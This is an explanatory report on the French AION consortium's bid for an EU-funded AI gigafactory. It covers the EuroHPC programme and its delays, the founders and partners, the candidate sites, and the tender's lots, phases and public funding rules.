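# The AION consortium's bid for a European AI gigafactory in France

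## The EU's AI gigafactory programme before the AION bid

AION is a consortium of eight French companies that wants to build a very large computing complex for artificial intelligence (AI) in France, with support from the European Union. Its members include the electricity company EDF, the telecoms groups Orange and Iliad, and the investment firm Ardian. They announced on 20 May 2026 that they would compete for one of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", according to an EDF press release (2026). The start-up news site Maddyness put the cost at nearly €10 billion and the eventual size at one gigawatt. The EU did not open its tender until 30 July 2026. By early December it had not chosen a winner, as the deadline for the larger projects had moved to 30 December and awards were expected in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de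 la UE*.

### Chips, megawatts and consortia

An AI gigafactory is a data centre, a site full of computers that customers use over a network. The computers do most of their work on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. AI models consist largely of simple multiplications, and an accelerator carries out thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few streams of instructions at a time. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. Because one generation of chips can be several times faster than the last, companies often state a cluster's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

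Customers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Between the two comes fine-tuning, which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* defines as adapting an existing model to specific tasks. Training a large model occupies many tightly connected chips for a limited period. Inference continues for as long as people use the model and is easier to spread over several sites.

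The usual measure of a data centre is the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). A count of chips soon goes out of date. EuroHPC JU, which runs the EU tender, says in *FAQs AI Gigafactories* that owners typically write off such equipment over five years. The power supply lasts longer and is harder to obtain. An analyst in Newsio's *Europe sets its sights on multi-billion-euro gigawatt factories* (2025) estimated that a gigafactory may take one to two years to build, and that generating capacity on that scale takes much longer.

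The number of chips at a site can be converted only roughly into megawatts. In an early plan for AION, Iliad's cloud subsidiary Scaleway equated 288,000 H100-equivalents with 200 megawatts, or about 700 watts each. The Swiss bank UBS, in an estimate also reported by Newsio, allowed 100 to 150 megawatts for a site with 100,000 advanced processors, or 1,000 to 1,500 watts each. The figures are closer than they look because UBS counted physical chips, and one new chip can match the computing power of several H100s.

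In 2025 the European Commission defined an AI gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 chips. The "giga" did not stand for a gigawatt, but The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* describes each site as having both one gigawatt of capacity and about 100,000 chips. UBS estimates that a gigawatt would run roughly seven to ten times that many chips. AION's planned first phase of 100 megawatts is therefore about the size of the gigafactory that the Commission first described, and the full gigawatt would be far larger.

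Few companies have the money, electricity and technical skill for such a project on their own, so companies bid as consortia, groups of organisations that work together on one project but otherwise remain separate. They may also set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to carry out the project. EuroHPC JU's draft presentation *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (May 2025) lists possible members, including suppliers of computing, networking and cooling equipment, cloud companies, energy providers, private investors and public development banks.

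### From AI factories to gigafactories

The gigafactory programme grew out of a smaller public one. The EU launched the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018 to share the cost of supercomputers with participating countries. In 2024 EuroHPC began to select sites for AI factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with data, training courses and technical advice, mainly for researchers, start-ups and small companies.

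EuroHPC chose the sites in three rounds, which EuroHPC JU (2025) listed when it announced the last of them:

- December 2024: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden
- March 2025: Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia
- October 2025: Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain

There are 19 AI factory sites in 16 countries. Some countries without a machine of their own have an "antenna", an office that gives local users remote access to an AI factory elsewhere. When it had counted only the first 13 sites, the Commission put total investment in the supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021–2027. Scaleway described its AION project as a continuation of AI Factory France, the French site. Two public bodies that lead that factory, the supercomputing agency GENCI and the research institute Inria, supported AION.

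Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the larger programme on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some weeks earlier, US President Donald Trump had presented Stargate, a private venture to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States, and LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe* treats the EU programme as a response to it. Von der Leyen's InvestAI initiative was to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the fund would finance four sites, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction.

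In EU usage, mobilising money includes attracting it from others, so the €20 billion was a target for public and private investment together. The Commission did not yet say how much of it would be public. It said that its initial funding would come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for technology, and that member states could add money from their regional development funds. InvestAI would have several layers with different levels of risk and return, and the EU budget would reduce the risk for the other investors.

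The European Commission gave more detail on the gigafactories in its *AI Continent Action Plan*, a policy paper on computing, data, skills and regulation published on 9 April 2025. The largest AI factories had up to 25,000 advanced processors, which the Commission argued was enough for the current generation of models but not for the next. Gigafactories would have more than 100,000, and the Commission now planned up to five. Unlike with AI factories, private companies would lead the projects and raise most of the money. EU and national grants would cover part of the cost, and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, would help attract investors.

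The purpose of the gigafactories was still changing. In February the Commission had described them as specialised in training very large models. By June it was also describing them as places to run models for users. The Action Plan refers to models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, while EuroHPC's draft presentation six weeks later refers to tens of trillions. A company planning a bid in the spring of 2025 knew roughly how many chips a site would have, but not what mix of customers it would serve or the terms of public funding.

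### The 2025 expressions of interest

Alongside the Action Plan, the Commission and EuroHPC invited companies to submit expressions of interest, which were outline proposals for a gigafactory. They wanted to know each project's partners, budget, location and technical design, and to discuss its feasibility with the people behind it. The invitation ran from 9 April to 20 June 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*.

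The Commission received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, and the respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Its later timeline of the programme gives the number of proposals as 77. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, recalled in November 2026 that the Commission had expected four or five participants, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

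Virkkunen also said that the companies were together ready to invest more than €230 billion. Eunews (2025) reported this as a pledge covering the next three to five years, but "pledge" is too strong, because Virkkunen said of the proposals at the same press conference, "It does not mean that all of them will materialise" (Kroet, 2025, *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*). The proposed investment was more than eleven times the €20 billion that the EU hoped to mobilise for a programme of at most five sites. The proposals averaged about 39,000 GPUs each (three million across 76 proposals), well under half the number that the Commission had set for a gigafactory, which also suggests that many were modest or incomplete.

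An expression of interest was not binding on anyone. The Commission stated that the submissions were "not formal applications" and would help it draw up a "non-binding roster" of potential candidates. A company that submitted one could still change its partners, shrink its plans or drop out. The EU had nothing to award yet, because in May 2025 EuroHPC still had to secure a budget from the EU and the member states, obtain a change in its founding law, define the InvestAI fund and clarify the state aid rules, which limit how far governments may subsidise companies. EuroHPC had also not published final selection criteria, so it could not have ranked the proposals.

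Respondents could discuss their projects with the Commission, and the EIB later offered them "tailored advisory support" to turn their ideas into projects that banks would finance, according to Mobile Europe. Because replying brought these benefits and no obligation, a company had reason to reply even if its plans were vague, so the €230 billion is weak evidence of how much investors would put in.

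The Commission kept the respondents' names confidential but left them free to identify themselves. Scaleway did so, and AION grew out of its response. The 2025 proposal was for 200 megawatts, a fifth of the size that the eight companies announced a year later. Taking part in 2025 did not entitle the consortium to a site, and it would still have to bid in the formal tender.

By late spring 2026, the field had shrunk from about 70 interested companies to about ten groups expected to bid, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen told ECO and other news outlets that the Commission had encouraged respondents to combine, so a single consortium's bid may include several of the original proposals.

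### Why the formal call kept slipping

In the Action Plan, the Commission promised to open the official call for binding bids in the last quarter of 2025. According to ECO, the Commission was at one point expected to choose the winners by the end of that year.

The first obstacle was EuroHPC's founding regulation, which covered supercomputers and AI factories but which the Commission considered "not fully equipped" to support gigafactories, according to a proposal published by the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget, 2025). On 15 July 2025, the Commission sent an amendment to the Council, where member states' governments vote on EU law (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025). The governments did not agree on a common position until 9 December.

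By then the date for the call had already moved. When the Commission and the EIB announced an agreement on 4 December to work together on financing, the call was due "around January or February" 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*. The Council of the European Union (2025) warned that the long negotiations could delay the amended law until at least 9 February, leaving governments less time to find their share of the money. Some governments hoped to use the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's fund for economic recovery after the pandemic, and EuroHPC had provisionally set August 2026 as the deadline for transferring money from it. The change to the regulation came sooner, on 16 January 2026.

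The second obstacle was national funding. Under the amended law, a member state that wanted a gigafactory on its territory had to promise, before the call opened, to pay its share. It would not yet know which project would win or exactly how much it would owe, because EuroHPC would set the amount only when it made the award. The participating states also had to sign a joint procurement agreement, a contract setting out how they and EuroHPC would buy computing time together. EuroHPC was still drafting that agreement when it gave the date of the call as "February 2026 or later".

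No call was issued in February. In April, Bertuzzi and Crofts (2026) wrote in *EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* that the programme risked stalling because of tight budgets, mounting delays and dependence on Nvidia. According to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, the requirement that private investors supply 65 percent of the financing was causing delays in some member states. Bidding was next due to start in May 2026, but the Polish digital minister Dariusz Standerski told Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga, in *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues*, that the start had slipped to July. Maria Nowicka, a researcher at the Brussels think tank Interface, said she had "lost count" of the delays.

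The eight companies presented AION in May 2026 without having seen the final rules. They expected the public sector to buy up to 35 percent of the site's output, worth perhaps several hundred million euros. LeMagIT noted, however, that the business model would remain speculative until the EU published the text of the call.

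## What AION announced and what it would build

Scaleway launched AION in June 2025 in response to the EU's invitation for expressions of interest. At that stage AION was one cloud company's project, with a list of supporters. Scaleway already ran a cluster of nearly 5,000 GPUs for researchers and start-ups, which it described as the first private AI cluster in France. It proposed several clusters with the combined power of more than 288,000 H100s, almost 60 times the number of GPUs in its existing cluster. Opcore, a data centre company that Iliad owns jointly with funds managed by the investment firm InfraVia, could host them in France. Scaleway did not give a cost or name a site.

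Six companies then joined Scaleway and its parent Iliad as founders: Ardian, Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, EDF and Orange. On 20 May 2026 the eight presented the project at a press conference near the Élysée, the French president's residence. Their joint statement, which Scaleway (2026) published that day, listed four principles (performance, trust, openness and responsibility) but gave no size, cost or location for the project.

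Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, told the Reuters reporters Crellin and Marchandon that the first phase would probably be around 100 megawatts and that the final aim was a gigawatt, which would effectively double France's computing capacity. Benoît Gaillochet, Ardian's head of infrastructure for Europe, told them that the project could cost the equivalent of half of the EU's €20 billion fund. Maddyness reported a cost of nearly €10 billion, while ChannelNews' *Scaleway embarque Ardian, Orange, EDF, Capgemini, Artefact et Bull dans son projet* put it at more than €10 billion, for more than a gigawatt.

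### An intention to bid

The eight companies did not submit a bid in May, because the EU had not opened a tender. Their statement that they had teamed up "to launch an ambitious bid" was easy to misread. Crellin and Marchandon correctly wrote that AION "will seek" EU funding, but The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* reported that the consortium "has bid" that sum. The article also used the wrong currency, since €10 billion was about $11.6 billion at the time.

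The EU opened its call for proposals on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *L'UE lance un appel à projet pour sept gigafactories d'IA* (2026). TeckNexus' *France’s AION Consortium Bids for EU AI Gigafactory* had described the call as already open and closing on 23 June, more than five weeks before it opened. The €10 billion was an estimate of the cost, but TeckNexus described it as "committed" investment. Iliad was the only founder that had put a figure on its own share, and its €4 billion depended on the bid succeeding.

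### The 2025 and 2026 designs

The plan of May 2026 would start at half the size of the 2025 proposal and end up five times as large.

| | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | Scaleway | Eight founding companies |
| First phase | Not stated | About 100 MW |
| Full size | 200 MW | 1 GW |
| Computing power | Over 288,000 H100-equivalents | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | About €10 billion |
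| Location | France, with Opcore as a possible host | Several sites in France |

Press coverage in May sometimes mixed up the two designs. In the clearest case, The Next Web described a 200-megawatt facility with 288,000 H100-equivalents but gave it the cost announced in 2026. Its list of partners also came from 2025, so it left out Ardian, Capgemini, EDF and Orange. The joint statement contained no figures, and the reporter evidently took the power and computing figures from Scaleway's 2025 announcement. DCD's *Ardian, Orange, EDF, Bull join Scaleway/Iliad’s gigafactory consortium* (2026) used the same two figures but correctly attributed them to Scaleway's earlier plan.

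The mistake changes the project's apparent cost per megawatt. €10 billion would work out to €50 million per megawatt for 200 megawatts, but €10 million per megawatt for a gigawatt.

The 2025 figures work out at about 694 watts per H100-equivalent, but the server version of the H100 draws up to about 700 watts by itself. A data centre must also power the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around each accelerator, as well as the cooling. At the 1,000 to 1,500 watts per accelerator that UBS allowed for a whole site, 288,000 actual H100s would need 288 to 432 megawatts.

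Scaleway's claim therefore requires chips that do roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as much computing per watt as an H100. This is plausible because Scaleway specified next-generation GPUs, although the gain between generations depends on the kind of calculation. Scaleway did not specify whether the 200 megawatts includes cooling. If it doesn't, the required gain would be smaller.

The founders have not published a chip count for the 2026 design. At the 2025 ratio, the first 100 megawatts would provide about 144,000 H100-equivalents and the full gigawatt about 1.44 million. The real numbers could be higher, since chips are likely to become more efficient before AION buys most of them.

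Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, promised that AION would use the best available GPUs without signing an exclusive deal with any supplier. LeMagIT expected customers to be able to choose between Nvidia, AMD and European chips.

### What the founders would contribute

The founders described their roles in general terms. EDF's representative, Béatrice Bigois, said the company intended to contribute fully, but she did not promise a particular site or amount of power. ChannelNews and NEI Magazine were more specific, and the table combines their accounts with the founders' statements.

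| Founder | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ardian | Private investment | Capital and experience with large infrastructure |
| Artefact | Data and AI consulting | Helping client companies put AI to use |
| Bull | Supercomputers | Computing hardware, a software platform and data science services |
| Capgemini | IT services | Fitting AI systems into clients' existing operations |
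| EDF | Electricity | Low-carbon power and access to grid connections |
| Iliad | Telecoms | Capital, networks and data centres |
| Orange | Telecoms | Networks, cloud services and security |
| Scaleway | Cloud computing | The platform through which customers would use the machines |

The eight companies belong to seven groups, since Scaleway is part of Iliad. They differ greatly in size. EDF had revenue of €113.3 billion in 2025, while Bull has revenue of €720 million and 3,000 employees.

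The French state completed its purchase of Bull from the IT group Atos on 31 March 2026, seven weeks before the AION announcement, at a valuation of up to €404 million, according to Reuters' *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*. The state now owns two of the founders, Bull and EDF. NEI Magazine and The Next Web both still described Bull as part of Atos.

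The founders did not announce how they would divide ownership or control. In the joint statement, Gaillochet described Ardian as joining Iliad and Orange to "steer" the consortium, with support from other industrial and technology companies. This suggests that the three would lead the project and the other founders would act more as suppliers, although EDF could have a larger role if AION builds on EDF's land.

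### The wider circle of partners

The joint statement also names 19 partners, which are not founders:

- chip designers SiPearl and VSORA, and the quantum computing company Quandela
- AI and software companies Hugging Face, LightOn, Multiverse Computing and ZML, and the research laboratory Kyutai
- public bodies GENCI and Inria
- data centre companies Opcore and Verne
- equipment and service companies Equans, Nokia, Schneider Electric and Sopra Steria
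- the bank Crédit Agricole and two health organisations, Future4Care and PariSanté Campus

With the eight founders, that makes 27. At the press conference, Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, spoke of "a first batch of 28 companies". The statement introduces its list with "such as", so it may omit one. LeMagIT reported 28 partners plus the founders in one place and a total of 28 companies in another. The total of 28 fits the published names better.

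Much of this group was already in place in 2025, when Scaleway named 11 supporters. Two of them, Artefact and Bull, became founders, and eight are still partners. Only H Company, a French AI start-up, is missing from the new list.

The number of founders and partners overstates how many independent organisations have publicly supported the project, because several partners have close ties to a founder. Ardian owns Verne, Iliad jointly owns Opcore, and Xavier Niel, who controls Iliad, co-founded Kyutai. Two founders have since formed closer ties with VSORA, which designs inference chips. Ardian announced in July 2026 that it had bought a minority stake in the company. Scaleway plans to install the first VSORA chips in the first half of 2027, according to Journal du Net's *AI Pulse 2026* (2026).

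Being a partner does not seem to involve a fixed commitment. According to LeMagIT, the companies all hope to run their clients' AI work at the gigafactory, and each would have to contribute in some way. The joint statement does not specify how much computing time any of them would buy.

Nor is membership exclusive, and by November 2026 one founder and three partners had also attached themselves to other gigafactory projects:

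- SiPearl is backing a European consortium called ÆTHER, which is to use its chips, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026).
- Bull signed a memorandum with the Czech operator České Radiokomunikace (CRA) to support a gigafactory in Czechia, as Boero (2026), in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*, reported in October.
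- Multiverse Computing agreed to take capacity at the same Czech site, according to Lupa.cz's *Obří české AI datacentrum bude používat servery vyrobené v Pardubicích*.
- Nokia joined the Swedish telecoms company Telia in a bid for sites around the Baltic, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

Backing more than one bid is ordinary business for a supplier. Bull could sell servers to both the Czech project and AION, and the EU may support up to seven sites. But when a company backs two bids, its name on AION's list is weak evidence that it expects AION to win.

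### Mistral's absence

Mistral AI, France's leading developer of large language models, was the most notable company missing from the consortium in May. OVHcloud, one of the largest French cloud companies, was also missing. Mistral could be a large customer for AION, and its use of the service could show other customers that it was good enough. Lucas said that Mistral "would have a natural place in this consortium" and that talks were under way.

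Mistral needed AION less than a smaller company would, because it was already arranging its own computing power. LeMagIT reported that Mistral wanted to act alone for now and had raised €830 million for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Mistral had also announced plans to invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden.

Mistral also backs Campus IA, a separate and much larger project at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. AFP's *En Seine-et-Marne, un gigantesque projet de centre de données* put the cost at €50 billion and named the other backers as the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Nvidia. The campus would have eleven data centres and about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, more than AION at full size, and the local prefect approved it on 29 July 2026, according to Lautier's *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne*.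 The first phase is due in 2028. The two projects are easy to confuse because Fouju is in the same département as one of AION's likely sites.

There is no report that Mistral has since joined AION. Scaleway, one of the founders, announced in October that it would offer Mistral Large 4 to its cloud customers, but supplying a model does not require Mistral to invest in AION or rent computing power from it. TelecomTV still listed Orange and Iliad as members in mid-November, and no founder has announced its departure.

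### Several sites

At the press conference, AION's founders said that they would spread the gigafactory over several sites in France. LeMagIT contrasted this plan with Microsoft's Fairwater complex in the United States, which is due to reach 3.3 gigawatts in 2027. Many reports, however, describe AION as one data centre, including those by Crellin and Marchandon, who wrote of "a data centre", and NEI Magazine, which wrote of a single "facility".

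Spreading the project across several sites makes it easier to find land and electricity, and AION can use sites that its members are already developing. It also gives customers somewhat less flexibility in how they use the computing capacity, because a gigawatt divided among several sites suits very large training runs less well than a gigawatt on one campus.

AION has not published a list of sites, and only one has been publicly confirmed by its owner. This is a campus that Ardian and Verne announced at the Choose France investment conference around the beginning of June 2026, and Ardian described it as one of the sites supporting AION's bid. It would cost up to €5 billion and have a target capacity of 500 megawatts, with a little over 200 megawatts ready by 2030. The companies said it would be in Île-de-France, the region around Paris, but did not give the exact location. Verne runs data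 centres in Iceland, Finland and the United Kingdom, and this would be its first project in France, according to DCD's *Ardian & Verne target 500MW data center campus in France* (2026).

The campus would serve others besides AION. Mathias Burghardt, who heads Ardian's French business, told the Financial Times (*French private equity group Ardian backs €5bn AI ‘gigafactory’ outside Paris*) that it would also appeal to American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The data centre would take up about a fifth of the site, with research and industrial units on the rest. The newspaper called the campus itself a "gigafactory", but it would count as an EU gigafactory only as part of a winning bid.

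The second likely site, according to LeMagIT, is a former coal-fired power station at Montereau, south-east of Paris, which EDF closed in 2004. In 2025 EDF and Opcore began exclusive negotiations over a data centre of several hundred megawatts there, in which Opcore would invest about €4 billion. They planned to open the first part in 2027. If that schedule holds, Montereau is a more plausible site than the Verne campus for AION's first 100 megawatts.

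LeMagIT also expected AION to use data centres belonging to Orange, without naming them. Orange has since announced exclusive talks with the infrastructure investor Morrison on a joint venture that they would own equally. Orange would transfer five of its main French data centres to the venture, at Chevilly-Larue, Aubervilliers, Chartres and Val-de-Reuil. The venture would invest €3 billion to bring them to 400 megawatts, nearly ten times their present capacity. The companies expect to sign by the end of 2026 and complete the deal in early 2027. Orange did not mention AION in the announcement. If AION uses these data centres, it may have to rent them from a company in which an outside investor has an equal say.

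The planned capacity of these sites is enough for the full gigawatt. The Verne campus and the Orange venture together aim for 900 megawatts, and Montereau would add several hundred more. But the owners plan to invest €12 billion in the sites, more than the estimated cost of AION, and intend to serve other customers. AION would therefore probably use only part of the space, and the founders have not announced how much it would use at each site or when.

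## How the EU tender works and what it pays for

Through the tender that opened on 30 July 2026, EuroHPC and national governments will buy computing time from up to seven gigafactories once the sites are running. The winning companies must build the sites with their own or borrowed money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules, under which AION would compete in the smaller of two categories.

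### A joint purchase by the EU and 18 countries

The tender's legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which amended EuroHPC's founding law and took effect on 20 January 2026. Its Article 12b requires EuroHPC to select gigafactories through a joint procurement with national authorities. The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and one or more countries must contribute at least as much. The Council of the EU changed the procurement rules proposed by the Commission to comply with the Financial Regulation, the law on how EU bodies spend money.

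Eighteen member states signed the agreement to buy together before the call opened. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists them by category, or "lot":

- Lot 1, for medium-sized gigafactories: Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as participating countries, with Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden as contributing countries
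- Lot 2, for large gigafactories: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain

EuroHPC accepts a bid only if the host country has formally committed money. Each country had to choose one lot, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation given to potential bidders on 16 June. Unless France changes its commitment, AION therefore belongs in Lot 1, even though a gigawatt is far more than either lot requires.

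EuroHPC runs the tender and signs the contracts on behalf of all the buyers. Several countries can share the matching contribution for one site. France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity and is looking for partners. If countries pay more than the EU does, the excess must comply with state aid rules.

### Computing time instead of grants

The purchase makes the public bodies anchor customers, meaning buyers who commit in advance. This makes the project easier to finance, because banks are more willing to lend to a data centre that already has a five-year contract with governments. The consortium still has to pay for the land, buildings, chips, electricity and staff.

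After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to get its first phase running. Payments start only after the site passes a technical audit and continue for five years. At the end of each quarter, the contractor can claim payment for services already delivered, according to EuroHPC JU. In phase one, a Lot 1 project can expect €100 million from the EU and at least as much from member states. Spread evenly over the five years, that is at least €10 million a quarter.

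Money that arrives this late is worth less to a builder than a grant of the same size. If the consortium's cost of capital is 8 percent a year, the €200 million is worth about €164 million on the day the site opens and about €146 million at signing, 18 months earlier. The consortium must also supply computing time in return.

In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU said it planned to let bidders choose between an upfront contribution to the computing equipment and periodic payments for computing time. It would have increased the periodic payments to reflect the project's cost of capital. The final call offers only the periodic payments, and the 17 percent limit applies to the payments themselves.

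The public buyers want more than access to bare chips. EuroHPC JU divides the services into three layers:

- Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, for expert users who install their own software.
- Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for developing, training and running models.
- Layer 3 consists of finished AI services, such as hosted models and document analysis, for public administrations and small companies.

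In the first contract, half of the computing time in Lot 1 goes to layer 3 and half to the other two layers. In Lot 2, layer 3 gets 40 percent. The buyers may adjust the initial mix by up to 10 percent and change it more freely in later contracts. They may also resell the time. When they need a large block of chips for a job such as training a large model, the operator must make its best efforts to provide it.

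### The two lots and two phases

Each gigafactory starts with a smaller first phase and expands in a second. The accelerator figures for phase two include those installed in phase one.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Phase one: minimum accelerators | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase one: EU money per project | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
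| Phase two: minimum accelerators | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Phase two: additional EU money per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| EU money per project, both phases | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| With equal national contributions | Up to €1 billion | Up to €2 billion |
| Minimum power after phase two | 120 MW | 150 MW |

EuroHPC did not raise its minimum chip counts between June and July, although news reports have given different figures. Its June presentation already listed minimums of 25,000 and 40,000 chips for phase one and 75,000 and 100,000 for phase two. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives only the phase two figures. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports a minimum of 100,000 chips for every site, which is wrong for Lot 1.

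The minimums are in H100-equivalents, so a bidder can meet them with far fewer chips if it uses faster ones. EuroHPC converts each type of chip with a performance index, in which the H100 scores 1 and a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system scores 7.26. About 3,400 of the Vera Rubin chips would be enough for phase one of Lot 1, and about 10,300 for phase two.

The Lot 2 minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents equals the capacity of about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips, far fewer than the 100,000 latest-generation chips the Commission first planned for each site. The minimum is still about four times the capacity of JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC uses as its benchmark for the most powerful AI factory.

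The power requirement is more demanding. One AMD chip on EuroHPC's list is rated at 6.80 H100-equivalents and draws 2,500 watts. Reaching 75,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11,000 of these chips, which would draw around 28 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. But Lot 1 requires 120 megawatts by phase two, unless the bidder can justify less.

AION's first 100 megawatts would provide an estimated 144,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Lot 1 requires after phase two, but AION would need another 20 megawatts to meet the power requirement. A consortium can build as much as it likes, but the EU will not pay more than the maximum for its lot.

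The rules also limit how AION can divide the project between several sites. In phase two, at least 75,000 of the accelerators must be at one site. For a project within a single country, the EU buys computing time only from the largest site, but a different site can take over that role in phase two if the bidder justifies the change. AION could start at Montereau and later supply the public buyers from the Verne campus.

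### Money that depends on the next EU budget

In phase one, the EU would spend €400 million on four Lot 1 projects and €600 million on three Lot 2 projects, or €1 billion in total. Phase two would add €1.6 billion for Lot 1 and €2.4 billion for Lot 2. This would bring the EU's total contribution to €5 billion, and matching contributions from member states would bring public spending to €10 billion.

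Only the first €1 billion of EU money comes from the current EU budget. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034, which member states had not agreed when the call opened, according to Open Future. EuroHPC JU also makes that €4 billion conditional on new funding programmes, a successor to EuroHPC, a financing decision and enough money in the annual budgets. The national contributions to phase two are only indicative. About €2 billion of the €10 billion in public money is therefore firm once the host countries confirm their share of phase one.

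EuroHPC still rejects any bid without a binding plan to reach the higher number of accelerators in phase two. The winning consortium must complete the expansion within 12 months of phase two formally starting and the public money becoming available. Bidders must assume in their financial projections that they will receive the full EU contribution and at least as much from member states. If the next budget provides less, a winning consortium will have to find other customers or investors for its expansion, or build less.

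### What the public share of 34 percent covers

The 34 percent figure is the EU's maximum contribution of 17 percent plus an equal contribution from member states. It is often rounded to 35 percent or a third. It applies only to the cost of the computing infrastructure, which EuroHPC JU calls "IT CAPEX" (capital expenditure on information technology).

Eligible costs include accelerators and other processors, memory, storage, network equipment, racks, the cooling and power equipment that serves them, the software needed to start operating, and the fibre link to an internet exchange. They exclude VAT, land, the building, site preparation, general utilities and all running costs, so public buyers cover less than 34 percent of a project's total cost.

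The share is even lower for large projects because the maximum amounts in euros also apply. In Lot 1, the EU contribution stops growing at €500 million, which is 17 percent of about €2.9 billion. If a project spends more than €2.9 billion on computing equipment, the public share falls. In Lot 2, this happens above about €5.9 billion. If AION costs €10 billion, the maximum of €1 billion from the EU and member states would be a tenth of the total.

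The 34 percent figure is not the public's share of the computing time, which could be much smaller. At an illustrative price of €3 an hour for one H100-equivalent, the €200 million in phase one of Lot 1 would buy about 67 million hours. A site with the minimum of 25,000 accelerators has nearly 1.1 billion hours available over five years, so public buyers would use about 6 percent of them, and a smaller share at a larger site. In May, AION's founders spoke of the public sector buying up to 35 percent of the site's output, which is much more than the final tender provides for.

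Companies may also seek other public support. EuroHPC will consider expected financing from the InvestAI fund and the EIB when it assesses a bid. Public bodies can contribute land, equipment or staff if they comply with state aid rules.

### From five sites to seven

By mid-2026 the programme had changed from four or five sites for €20 billion, including private money, to seven sites with €10 billion in public money. Under the earlier plan, the Commission would have paid 17 percent, member states another 17 percent and industry 66 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The public share of the €20 billion was therefore €6.8 billion.

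In the new plan, the Commission expects at least €20 billion of private money on top of €10 billion of public money, for a total of at least €30 billion. The public share is still about a third. Total investment would be about €4.3 billion per site, up from €4 billion in the old plan for five sites. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

The new design spreads a small amount of committed money over more projects. Five sites in the old plan would have needed an average of €680 million each from the EU, so the €1 billion in the current budget would have fully covered the EU's share of only one. With two phases, the EU can start seven and leave most of the cost to the next budget. More countries can also host a site. EuroHPC expects gigafactories in at least seven member states (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).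 The drawback is that seven sites could get public money for their first phase but none for their second.

### Who may bid

Companies can bid alone, as a group or through a special purpose vehicle, which EuroHPC prefers but does not require. If a group bids without one, every member is liable for the whole contract. A special purpose vehicle must exist before the bidding deadline, so AION's founders would have to agree by then on how to divide its ownership. EuroHPC extended the Lot 1 deadline from 12 November 2026 to 4 February 2027 to give member states more time to settle their budgets.

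The lead member, called the coordinator, must be under EU control, and the sites must be in the EU. Other members may come from a longer list of countries that includes the United States.

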